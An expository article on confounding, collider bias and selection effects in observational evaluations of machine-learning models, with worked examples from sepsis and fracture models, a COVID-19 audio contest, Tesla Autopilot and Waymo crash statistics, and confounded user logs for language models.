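# Confounding, collider bias and selection effects in observational evaluations of machine-learning models

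## Observational evaluations and the causal diagrams used to check them

An observational evaluation judges a machine-learning model's performance or fairness from data in which nobody randomised testing, treatment or the choice of model. The data are mostly by-products of other work, such as hospital records, usage logs, crash reports and court files. They are cheap and often very large, and may be the only evidence available for a model already in service. But people and cases do not enter these records at random, and the reasons for their inclusion can raise or lower a model's measured accuracy without any change in the model.

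Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model computes a risk score for every admitted patient and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. After a year, analysts compare the scores in the hospital's records with the patients' sepsis diagnoses. Nothing in those records was randomized. Doctors chose whom to test for infection, sometimes because of an alert. Some patients got antibiotics early and never developed the sepsis that the model had predicted. Others died of something else or moved to another hospital.

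A randomised evaluation would leave at least one of these steps to chance. The hospital could draw lots to decide whose alerts reach the staff, then compare deaths between the two groups. Or it could test a random sample of patients for sepsis, whatever their scores, and measure the model's accuracy in that sample. Patients' traits don't influence a random draw, so a trait can be related to both the draw and the outcome only by coincidence. This protects only the step that is randomised. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) shows that a randomised trial can still be biased if patients later drop out for reasons connected with both their treatment and their illness.

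### Measures of performance and the estimand

Five measures recur in evaluations of this kind.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should develop sepsis.
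- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Hundreds of US hospitals began using the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a later evaluation on 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and left 83% of the others unflagged. Its positive predictive value was only 12%, and its AUROC was 0.63. These figures are consistent with sepsis in roughly 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations. At that rate, the model would flag 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis and 159 of the 934 without it, so 22 of 181 alerts would be correct. If the same model were used in a unit where 200 in 1,000 patients develop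 sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity did not change, its positive predictive value would rise to about 33%.

A performance figure describes how a model performs in a particular population. The estimand is the exact quantity that evaluators set out to estimate, including the population and the conditions of use. For example, "the sensitivity of the sepsis model at its present threshold among all adults whom this hospital will admit next year" is much closer to an estimand than "the accuracy of the sepsis model", which is too vague. Those adults are the target population, the people or cases on which the hospital will use the model, as opposed to those in the test data.

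Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that nobody should call a prediction model "valid" without saying for whom and where. They discuss T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Tests in Manchester hospitals support its use there, but a London hospital would need its own test, because its patients may differ in their characteristics, their underlying risk and how the predictors relate to the outcome. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* adds that populations and measurement procedures also change over time, so no test can establish a model's validity permanently.

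Even with the population fixed, asking whether the sepsis model is any good can mean three things. The first is how well the model predicts in the target population, a descriptive question that requires records representative of those patients. The second is whether the model does better than an alternative, such as an older score or the doctors' unaided judgement. This comparison is fairly simple if both have scored the same patients, but if they were used on different wards, differences between the patients also affect the result. If doing better means that fewer patients die, the answer cannot be determined from accuracy figures alone. The third is whether the model serves groups of patients equally well, which requires separate figures for each group.

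A model's overall accuracy, its advantage over a simpler model and its performance across groups can lead to different conclusions. *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* (Ihenetu, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that health authorities in North West London had commissioned to find people with undiagnosed high blood pressure. The study took the model's predictions for 1.8 million people and followed their medical records for a year. Sensitivity and specificity were moderate, at 62.7% and 60.7%. A plain regression on age group, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation performed almost identically, at 62.8% and 61.0%. The model's performance differed greatly between groups. After adjustment for age, sex and deprivation, it caught a larger share of true cases among Black patients than among Asian patients, and also raised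 more false alarms.

### Three patterns in a causal diagram

Analysts draw a causal diagram of the process that produced such figures to see what could distort them. The diagram, also called a directed acyclic graph, shows variables as points and direct causal effects as arrows. "Acyclic" means that no variable can cause itself through a loop. Hernán and colleagues require the diagram to include every common cause of any two variables in it, measured or not. Analysts who leave out an arrow are making a substantial claim, that one variable has no direct effect on another. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, smoking leads people to carry matches and also causes lung cancer. The diagram has no arrow from matches to cancer, which means that taking away people's matches would not change their cancer risk.

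Adjusting for a variable, whether by matching, standardisation or a regression model, amounts to comparing only cases that share its value. The result of adjusting depends on the directions of the arrows in the causal diagram.

In the matches example, smoking is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the two things being compared. It makes them correlated even though neither affects the other. The same could happen if the hospital used a new version of its model for most emergency patients and the old version for most surgical patients. Patient type would then influence both which version scored a patient and how easy sepsis was to predict. One version could show a higher AUROC just because it had the easier patients. Adjusting for patient type removes this false association.

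In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, called the mediator. For example, an alert leads to earlier antibiotics, which improve survival. An analyst who estimates the alerts' effect on survival by comparing only patients who got antibiotics equally early leaves out the benefit of earlier antibiotics. If alerts affected survival only through earlier antibiotics, the measured effect would be zero.

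A collider is a variable caused by two others, and adjusting for it creates an association between them. Hernán and colleagues give the example of heart disease, which can be caused by a certain gene variant or by smoking. In the whole population, the two causes are unrelated. Among people with heart disease, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else must have caused their disease. Adjusting for an effect of the collider, such as taking a heart drug, also creates an association between the two causes.

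For the sepsis model, transfer to intensive care could be a collider. A high score makes transfer more likely, and so does a doctor's worry about signs of infection missing from the model's data. A patient in intensive care with a low score is probably there because a doctor was worried, often with good reason. Low scores in intensive care therefore tend to go together with these missing signs, and evaluating the model only on intensive care patients can make it look worse than it is across the hospital.

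One variable can fill two of these roles. In the antibiotics example, the severity of a patient's illness also affects both treatment timing and survival. Timing is then a mediator between the alert and survival, and also a collider between the alert and illness severity. Adjusting for timing can block a real effect and open a non-causal path. The University of Oxford's *Causal biases* illustrates these two problems with separate diagrams.

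A larger data set shrinks chance associations but does not change the size of associations that come from the structure of the diagram.

### Restricting the data is a form of adjusting

An analyst who studies only intensive-care patients has adjusted for intensive care, perhaps without noticing. Adjustment compares patients who share a value of the variable, and here the dataset contains only one value. Choosing the dataset can therefore introduce bias before any analysis begins.

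*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) is the classic statement of the problem. Berkson examined a supposed link between gallbladder disease and diabetes. Some doctors were then removing gallbladders to treat diabetes, according to Downey in *Jumping to Conclusions*. Berkson imagined a population in which the two diseases were unrelated and each brought people to hospital. The diseases were still associated among the hospital's patients.

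A short calculation explains both the effect and its direction. The usual measure of association between two diseases is the odds ratio, which equals 1 when they are unrelated. Admission multiplies the number of people in each category by that category's chance of admission, so

odds ratio in hospital = odds ratio in population × (chance with both diseases × chance with neither) ÷ (chance with only the first × chance with only the second).

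With the admission chances in Downey's simplified version of the example, the last factor is about 0.39, and two unrelated diseases appear to protect against each other. Other admission patterns make unrelated diseases appear to occur together. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* reports that David Sackett checked for the bias in real interview data about respiratory disease and disorders of movement. The odds ratio was 1.06 in the general population and 4.06 among people who had recently been in hospital.

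Berkson's warning does not always apply. In *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic* (1954), Kraus complained of "oversuspiciousness" towards hospital data. If smoking does not alter the chance that a person with a given disease enters hospital, the last factor in the formula is 1, and the association between smoking and lung cancer is the same in the hospital as in the population. The bias arises only when selection depends on both variables, or on causes of both.

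Later work on causal graphs generalized the argument. Hernán and colleagues credit Judea Pearl, and Peter Spirtes and colleagues, with first using diagrams to describe conditioning on a common effect. They then show that volunteer bias, non-response, loss to follow-up and several other biases with separate names in epidemiology are all examples of it, and they propose to reserve the term "selection bias" for such cases. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that the term also has an older, looser meaning, an unrepresentative sample.

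Evaluations of models also need a looser meaning of selection bias, because selection can change a performance figure without any collider. Here the term means error that arises because entry into the data depends on variables related to what is being measured. If entry depends only on whether a person has the condition, positive predictive value changes but sensitivity and specificity do not. Selection based only on the model's score has the opposite effect, changing sensitivity and specificity but not positive predictive value.

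In the blood-pressure study, Ihenetu and colleagues could establish the true status of only 19% of the people in their data, those with a diagnosis or at least one blood-pressure reading during the year. They relied on sensitivity and specificity because differences in recording between people with and without the condition do not bias those two measures. But recording also depended on age, rising from 8% of those aged 16 to 19 to 47% of those aged 80 or over. The model's predictions depended heavily on age too. It flagged 96% of people in their seventies and almost nobody between 20 and 39. As a result, it flagged 40% of the people with a known status, compared with 22% of everyone. When the researchers counted everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, specificity rose by 17 percentage points. It had been slightly higher for women, whose status was known more often, and became slightly higher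 for men. Neither estimate is quite right. The model's users need the figure for all registered adults, but the main analysis estimates it for people whom someone had a reason to measure, and the second analysis counts some people with undiagnosed high blood pressure as healthy.

The cases in a restricted data set can also be a model's answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) applies the same kind of diagram to tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A model can be correct because it worked the problem out or because it copied a cue, so correctness is a collider. Keeping only the correct answers, though it seems sensible, therefore creates an association between these two causes.

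### Deciding what to adjust for

Adjusting for a variable can remove bias from one comparison and introduce it into another, so the old advice to adjust for every recorded variable is unsafe. A variable's role also depends on the question. Patient type is a confounder when the hospital compares two versions of its model, but the mix of patient types is part of the estimand when the hospital wants to know one version's sensitivity among next year's patients. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes a related error, the "Table 2 fallacy", in which researchers fit one regression and interpret every coefficient as an effect, even though a confounder for one effect may be a mediator or collider for another.

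Statistical tests rarely reveal whether a variable is a common cause, a link in a causal chain or a collider. Suppose two variables are associated, but the association disappears among cases with the same value of a third. The third variable could be a common cause of the other two or a link in a chain between them, because both diagrams predict this pattern. A collider produces a different pattern, in which an association appears only after adjustment, but an analyst who has data only on selected cases has no unadjusted association for comparison.

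*Causal Confirmation Measures* discusses the well-known case of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women applied more often to majors with low admission rates. An analyst who treats the choice of major as a confounder compares men and women within majors and finds no bias against women. Using the same data, an analyst who treats that choice as a consequence of the applicant's sex, and so as a mediator, does not adjust for it and keeps the overall gap in admission rates.

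A variable fixed before treatment cannot mediate the treatment's effect, but it can still be a collider. In M bias, one cause of the collider also influences the treatment and another influences the outcome, and the collider and both causes may precede treatment.

In *The history of confounding*, Vandenbroucke describes reasoning about confounding as almost entirely a priori, something researchers impose on the data. The hospital's analysts should draw the diagram for their estimand before they choose what to adjust for, and include whatever determines which records reach the file. They should adjust for confounders, leave mediators unadjusted when they want the total effect, and avoid adjusting for or restricting on colliders where they can. To tell which variables are confounders, mediators or colliders, they will have to ask the people who order the tests and answer the alerts.

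## When the circumstances of a test explain the score

Confounding can raise a model's score because of the conditions under which its test cases were recorded. For example, when a patient needs a hip X-ray after a fall, hospital staff may mark the order urgent and use the emergency department's scanner. A patient with an old ache may instead wait for an appointment on another machine. The reason for the X-ray then affects both how the image looks and how likely it is to show a fracture. A network that recognised only the scanner could still score above chance at finding fractures.

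### Hip X-rays and COVID-19 recordings

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how much a fracture detector depended on such cues. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of them with a fracture. A network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into numerical features, which the researchers used to try to predict 20 variables: fracture, five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order.

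All 20 predictions beat chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the order was urgent and 0.78 for fracture. Most of the other variables were associated with fracture, and a model that used only the hospital's procedures predicted fracture better than the X-ray model did, with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve that model.

The researchers then changed the test set but not the detector. For each X-ray with a fracture, they kept one fracture-free X-ray with similar recorded traits and dropped the other fracture-free X-rays. The study's preprint (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) lists the sensitivity and specificity for each version of the test.

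| Test set | X-rays | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test X-rays | 5,970 | 0.78 | 74% | 74% |
| Fracture-free X-rays chosen at random | 416 | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| Matched on all patient traits | 416 | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital procedures | 411 | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

Sensitivity hardly changed because every version of the test set contained the same 207 fracture X-rays. The change came from false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged 63% of the fracture-free patients once they resembled the fracture patients in age, symptoms, scanner and urgency. Its AUROC was 0.52, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so it may detect fractures slightly better than chance, but not much better.

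The original 0.78 was a fair estimate of how well the model would rank patients at Mount Sinai, as long as the hospitals kept their scanners and routines, but a poor estimate of how well it could detect a broken bone. Badgeley and colleagues argue that this difference matters little if the model is used alone, but that a radiologist who already knows the patient fell may count the same evidence twice. They simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient traits as if the two were independent. The resulting AUROC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on both together.

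Matching does not lower every model's score. The researchers repeated the test on a hip-fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That detector first cropped the image to the hip joint, which removes cues near the edges, and processed it at a much higher resolution. Its training set also had twice as many images and a higher share of fractures. However, the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less demanding.

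The data for a 2021 contest to detect COVID-19 from sound contained a cue created by the way the organisers had assembled them. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* (Coppock, Akman and colleagues, 2023) describes how 19 teams tried to identify infected people from recordings of coughs or speech. The organisers scored each entry by the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%. The best cough entry scored 75.9%.

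Every recording with a sample rate below 12 kHz (12,000 measurements of the sound per second) came from an infected person. There were 30 such recordings in the cough contest and 37 in the speech contest. The app accepted low sample rates in the first weeks of data collection. The survey in those weeks also had an answer that could mean either "tested negative" or "not tested", so the organisers used no negative cases from that period. An early recording date therefore led to both low sample rates and a positive label.

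Most teams' models labelled all the low-rate recordings correctly. When the organisers removed these recordings from the test, their own cough model's score fell from 73.8% to 68.6%, and their speech model's from 72.1% to 70.9%. In addition, all the uninfected people had made their recordings in the summer of 2020, when flu was rare, so a cough was a stronger sign of COVID-19 in these data than it would be in winter. The organisers recommended matching on age, sex, symptoms, place and date, as a later study of COVID-19 audio did.

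The scanner cue would keep working at Mount Sinai until the hospitals changed their machines, but the sample-rate cue would fail in any app that recorded everybody the same way. The 73.8% therefore did not apply to any population in which someone might use the test. Both studies are old, and both models had few positive examples to learn from (572 fracture X-rays and 71 infected people's coughs). Badgeley and colleagues suspect that this shortage led their model to rely on the irrelevant cues. Neither result is a good guide to how often present-day models, trained on far more data, rely on such cues.

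### Easier roads and Simpson's paradox

In driving, the circumstance that matters most is the type of road. People use driver-assistance systems mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city roads. The invented figures below show how misleading comparing totals can be.

| | System: miles | System: crashes per million miles | Humans: miles | Humans: crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
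| Highway | 9 million | 0.6 | 4 million | 0.5 |
| City | 1 million | 3.3 | 6 million | 3.0 |
| All roads | 10 million | 0.87 | 10 million | 2.0 |

The system's overall crash rate is less than half the human rate, yet the system crashes more often on both kinds of road. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It occurs because an overall rate is an average of the rates on each kind of road, weighted by miles, and most of the system's miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer. The reversal is possible here because the system's rates (0.6 to 3.3) overlap with the human rates (0.5 to 3.0). If the system crashed more often on highways than humans did in cities, no mix of roads could make it look safer.

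Standardisation replaces the two different sets of weights with one common set:

standardised rate = sum over road types of (share of miles on that road type in the standard population × crash rate on that road type).

With the human mix of roads as the standard, the system's rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 3.3 = 2.22, 11% above the human rate of 2.0. With the system's own mix as the standard, the human rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.75, and the system's rate of 0.87 is 16% above it. Both answers are correct, but the first describes what would happen if the system took over all human driving, and the second describes what would happen if people took over the system's present trips.

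The method needs data for every road type. If the system had never driven in a city, there would be no city rate to put in the formula. Sparse data also make the result unreliable. The system's city rate comes from about three crashes, and standardisation raises the weight of that rate from 10% to 60%. With two city crashes, the standardised rate would have been 1.44, well below the human rate, and with five it would have been 3.24.

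### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must constantly supervise it. From 2018 the company published quarterly crash rates for cars with Autopilot on, and for cars with Autopilot off but other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, on. Up to early 2021, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot on. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of this gap was due to differences in the types of road driven. A study of 28 cars, nearly all Teslas, had found that 93% of miles with Autopilot were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of miles without it.

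Tesla did not publish separate rates for each kind of road, so Goodall could not apply the standardisation formula directly. He used a ratio from a large US study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars, in which crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them. If Autopilot's freeway rate is r and the same ratio holds, its published rate is 0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r, or about 1.07r. The published rate for the first quarter of 2021 was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, which makes r about 22.3. Goodall then applied the US study's mix of roads, 28% freeway and 72% other, and got an adjusted rate of 38.6. The rate without Autopilot rose only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those cars were already driven on a similar mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrank from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters it shrank from 43% to 10%, and in two of them the adjusted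 rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

The result is sensitive to the borrowed ratio. With Goodall's other figures unchanged, a ratio of about 2.3 would eliminate Autopilot's remaining 10% advantage. A ratio based on airbag deployments is also plausible, because Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deploys. In the US study, airbag deployments were slightly more frequent on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) than elsewhere (26), and using that ratio would raise Autopilot's advantage to about 47%. But the airbag figures come from only about nine crashes. Goodall used a broader category of severe and police-reportable crashes and judged it the closest match to Tesla's definition.

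Driving with Autopilot differs from driving without it in more than road type. Some features do not work in rain or snow, and drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla does still count a crash as an Autopilot crash if it happens within five seconds of switching off. Owners' ages matter less for this comparison, because adjusting for them raised both crash rates, with and without Autopilot, by about 11%. They would matter in a comparison with the general public, since Tesla owners are concentrated in the age groups that crash least.

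In January 2023 Tesla revised its past figures and combined all driving without Autopilot into one category. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared the old and new versions. For the first quarter of 2021, the old crash rate without Autopilot was 48.8 with safety features on and 102.2 with them off, while the new combined rate was 101.6. That combined rate would make sense only if drivers had the features off for nearly all of their miles, but automatic emergency braking turns on by default each time the car starts. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data, but could confirm none. The revision raises Autopilot's unadjusted advantage in that quarter from 51% to 79%. Adjusting for road type cannot correct this comparison, because it is unclear what driving the group without Autopilot includes.

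### Driverless taxis

Robotaxis drive without a supervisor in the car, so their operators can compare them with human drivers in the same cities. The main difficulty is deciding which crashes to count. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until 2025 this included very minor ones, such as a car scraping its underside at the entrance to a car park. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Comparing the two kinds of record directly would make robotaxis look far worse than they are.

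In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, tried to compare the crashes of automated cars and human drivers on the same scale. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was not engaged, then read the companies' descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these to the police. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so they could compare rates only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 of the crashes in this 22%, over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

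The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that part of this variation may come from inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. Whatever the cause, the overall figure of 68% depends on how many miles come from each city, and it does not predict the difference in a new city.

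Aligning the reporting thresholds leaves errors in both directions. The researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but only the human crashes that people did report, which biases the comparison against Waymo. But the companies wrote the crash descriptions, which can omit details. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model grade such descriptions by a similar standard. Among 512 crashes whose reports listed a police agency in another field, the model graded 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. Researchers reading the same descriptions are likely to miss some of these crashes too. Still, Waymo's count would have to rise from 64 crashes to about 200 to cancel out a 68% difference.

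Some signs of severity that seem objective also mean different things for automated and human-driven cars. In the federal reports that Jang studied, tow trucks took away only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, even though the automated car was more often the one hit while standing still. Operators retrieve any car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing accidents made up 10.3 times as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing accidents remained. Damage thresholds have a similar problem, because a light impact can break an expensive sensor.

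Empty cars affect the injury figures. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. In Jang's comparison of driverless and human crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% among driverless crashes with a passenger, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Comparing only crashes introduces its own biases, and trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed. Whether to adjust for passengers depends on the estimand. Empty cars should be counted as they are when a city wants to know how many people get hurt per mile, but their effect should be removed when testing whether the software drives more safely than a person.

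Waymo also had no driverless service on freeways during the IIHS study, while the Inquirer reports that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Crashes per mile are generally less frequent on freeways, so including them lowers the human rate and makes the comparison understate Waymo's advantage on the streets where it drove. The comparison doesn't measure how safely the cars would drive on freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, have since calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets in several cities, for use in later comparisons.

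Comparisons that do not rely on judging what a person would report also favour Waymo. Waymo reports that over about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. These percentages imply about 78 airbag crashes instead of 435, and about three serious-injury crashes instead of 58. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Against newer human-driven cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the gap.

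Comparing two kinds of rear-end crash gives a partial check on unrecorded differences. If Waymo's cars crashed less only because they drove on quieter streets, they should be rear-ended less often and rear-end others less often by roughly the same percentage. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, but rear-ended others 91% less often. Quieter streets could explain the first difference but not most of the second. This comparison would exaggerate Waymo's advantage if abrupt braking by its cars caused others to hit them.

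### Matching and what it leaves out

An analyst could match each robotaxi trip to a human trip in the same city, on the same kind of road and at the same hour. Unlike standardisation, which keeps all the data and changes the weights, matching drops any case without a partner, and the losses grow quickly with the number of variables. If each of the 19 variables in the hip study had only two values, there would be 524,288 possible combinations, far more than the 5,970 X-rays in the test set. Exact matches would have been very rare, so Badgeley and colleagues used the most similar fracture-free X-ray instead. They still discarded 93% of the images, and only 186 of 2,256 patients remained.

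Matching also changes the test population. The average age in the hip study's test set was 61 before matching and 74 after. Fractures made up 3% of the full test set and half of each matched set. In the preprint, dropping most of the fracture-free X-rays at random raised the positive predictive value from 9% to 76%. A matched test can reveal what a model relies on, but a hospital should not use it to predict how many of the model's alerts will be correct.

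Both methods balance only the variables that the analyst has recorded and chosen. In the hip study, the AUROC was still 0.76 after matching on age and sex alone, and researchers with no other records could have concluded that the model was detecting fractures. They would have missed the symptoms, scanners and urgency of the orders that explained its score. Teams in the COVID-19 contest were in a similar position, because the organisers gave them little information about the recordings beyond the infection labels.

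An unrecorded difference within a stratum can even reverse a standardised comparison. Suppose that humans drive 80% of their highway miles in dry weather, with 0.4 crashes per million miles, and 20% in the wet, with 0.9. Their overall highway rate is 0.5. A system that drives only in dry weather has 0.45 crashes per million highway miles. This is 10% lower than the overall human highway rate, but 12.5% higher than the human rate in dry weather. Changing the weights for highway and city miles does not help, because the highway rates being compared already cover different weather. Matching on road type also fails, because it would still pair some of the system's dry miles with human miles in the rain.

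## When users and developers choose what is compared

Researchers could at least have recorded the weather, the road or the scanner, but comparisons of language models and coding tools also depend on people's preferences and plans, which datasets seldom include. Users pick the model they expect to like and then rate it. Developers choose what to train their models on and which versions to enter in a public ranking. Programmers in experiments choose which of their tasks to submit. Any of these choices can widen, hide or reverse the measured difference between two systems.

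### Ratings from people who picked the model

A service can save money by using a router, a program that chooses which of several models answers each query. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a router that sends harder queries to a larger model can make that model look worse in a comparison of average results. The service's engineers can at least look up how the router decides, whereas when users choose the model, their reasons are mostly missing from the usage log.

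Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study logs of this kind. Their causal diagram has five variables:

- X, the recorded context, such as the prompt
- U, the user's hidden state, meaning tastes, skills and circumstances that the log leaves out
- A, the chosen model
- M, the output that the model generates
- Y, the outcome, such as a rating between 0 and 1

U is a confounder because it influences both the choice of model, A, and the outcome, Y. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its summaries higher. A programmer's familiarity with a project may affect both which coding assistant they use and whether its patch works.

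The diagram also has no arrow from U to M, which means that the user's hidden state does not affect the output once the prompt and the model are fixed. It has no arrow from A to Y either, which means that the model affects the rating only through its output. This second assumption would fail if users rated a model higher because its name was famous.

The figures below are invented to show how this confounding can affect a comparison. Of the people who send a certain prompt, half prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones. One model writes short answers, the other writes long ones, and 90% of users pick the model that matches their preference.

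| | Rating from people who like short answers | Rating from people who like detail | Average in the log | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Long answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

In the log, the short-answer model leads 0.84 to 0.77. If everyone tried both models, the other would lead 0.65 to 0.60.

Comparing ratings of identical outputs does not solve the problem. The same short answer averages 0.84 among the people who received it in the log, most of whom wanted a short answer, but would average 0.60 among everyone who sent the prompt. Evaluators therefore cannot determine a model's value from the log alone, because a log of any size is compatible with many combinations of hidden tastes and true ratings.

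### What an experiment and a replay add

Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with a small randomised experiment that assigns each user a model at random, and a replay in which researchers run the candidate models again on stored prompts. The replay produces outputs but no ratings.

Their main result is an identification theorem. It gives conditions under which data of these kinds, if there were enough of them, would determine how good each model is. The notation do(A = a) means that somebody sets the model to a for everyone instead of letting users choose. Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment among users with context x who received output m. Then

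q(x, a) = E[Y(do(A = a)) | X = x] = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn from model a's replayed outputs on x, and

μ(a) = E[q(X, a)], with X drawn from the contexts of the target population.

Here q(x, a) is the average outcome that model a would achieve in context x, and μ(a) is the average of q(x, a) over all contexts. To estimate them, analysts use the experiment to learn how users rate each kind of output, score each model's replay outputs accordingly, and average the scores.

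The proof has four steps.

1. In the experiment, the user's hidden state is unrelated to the model, because chance assigned it. The hidden state does not influence the output either. The users who receive a given output therefore have the same mix of tastes as all users with that context, and r(x, m) is the average rating that this whole group would give.
2. The theorem assumes that a given user would rate a given output the same way inside and outside the experiment, so the scoring rule carries over to ordinary use.
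3. It also assumes that the replay reproduces what each model would have written in service, and that similar outputs appeared in the experiment. Averaging the scoring rule over the replayed outputs then gives q(x, a).
4. If the experiment's contexts are representative of the target population, averaging over them gives μ(a).

This argument does not rely on the log, which Jin and Syrgkanis use only afterwards to make the estimates less noisy. They describe both the experiment and the replay as necessary, but for models in the experiment, simply comparing average ratings between the randomised groups would also be unbiased. The practical benefit of the replay is that ratings of one model's outputs can help to score another's, which matters when the experiment is small.

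The theorem assumes that hidden states do not affect outputs, which restricts it to a single round with one prompt and one output. The method therefore does not cover ordinary back-and-forth chats, or coding sessions in which a programmer keeps correcting an agent. In such conversations, an impatient user writes different follow-up messages from a patient one, and these messages affect the model's later answers. Replaying the stored messages would not help, because the user wrote them in reply to a different model. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations would also violate the assumption, unless the stored context includes those memories.

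### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimators on news summaries and code patches. Each estimator predicts a rating from a context and an output, then recommends the model with the highest predicted rating for that context. The researchers measured regret, the average difference in rating between the best model for each context and the recommended one.

For the summaries, they used 48 news articles and 20 summarisation systems, and a language model graded each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. They varied the strength of the confounding, the amount of data and other conditions across 48 settings. In the table, excess regret is the average percentage by which an estimator's regret exceeded that of the best estimator in the same setting.

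| Estimator | Role of the log | Role of the experiment | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pooled with the experiment | Sets the log's weight in the pool | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Sole source of ratings | None | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | Sole source of ratings | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | First prediction | Correction | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | First prediction and part of the correction | Rest of the correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
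| Representation-EXP | Simplified description of each output | Sole source of ratings | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The log-only estimator came second despite having no protection against confounding, because it had far more data than the experiment could supply and because a biased rating harms a recommendation only if it changes which model comes first. With 2,000 log records and only 20 randomised ratings, the experiment-only estimator had a regret of 0.0170, against 0.0128 for the best estimator that used the log. With 200 randomised ratings, its regret fell to 0.0121, slightly lower than that of any other estimator.

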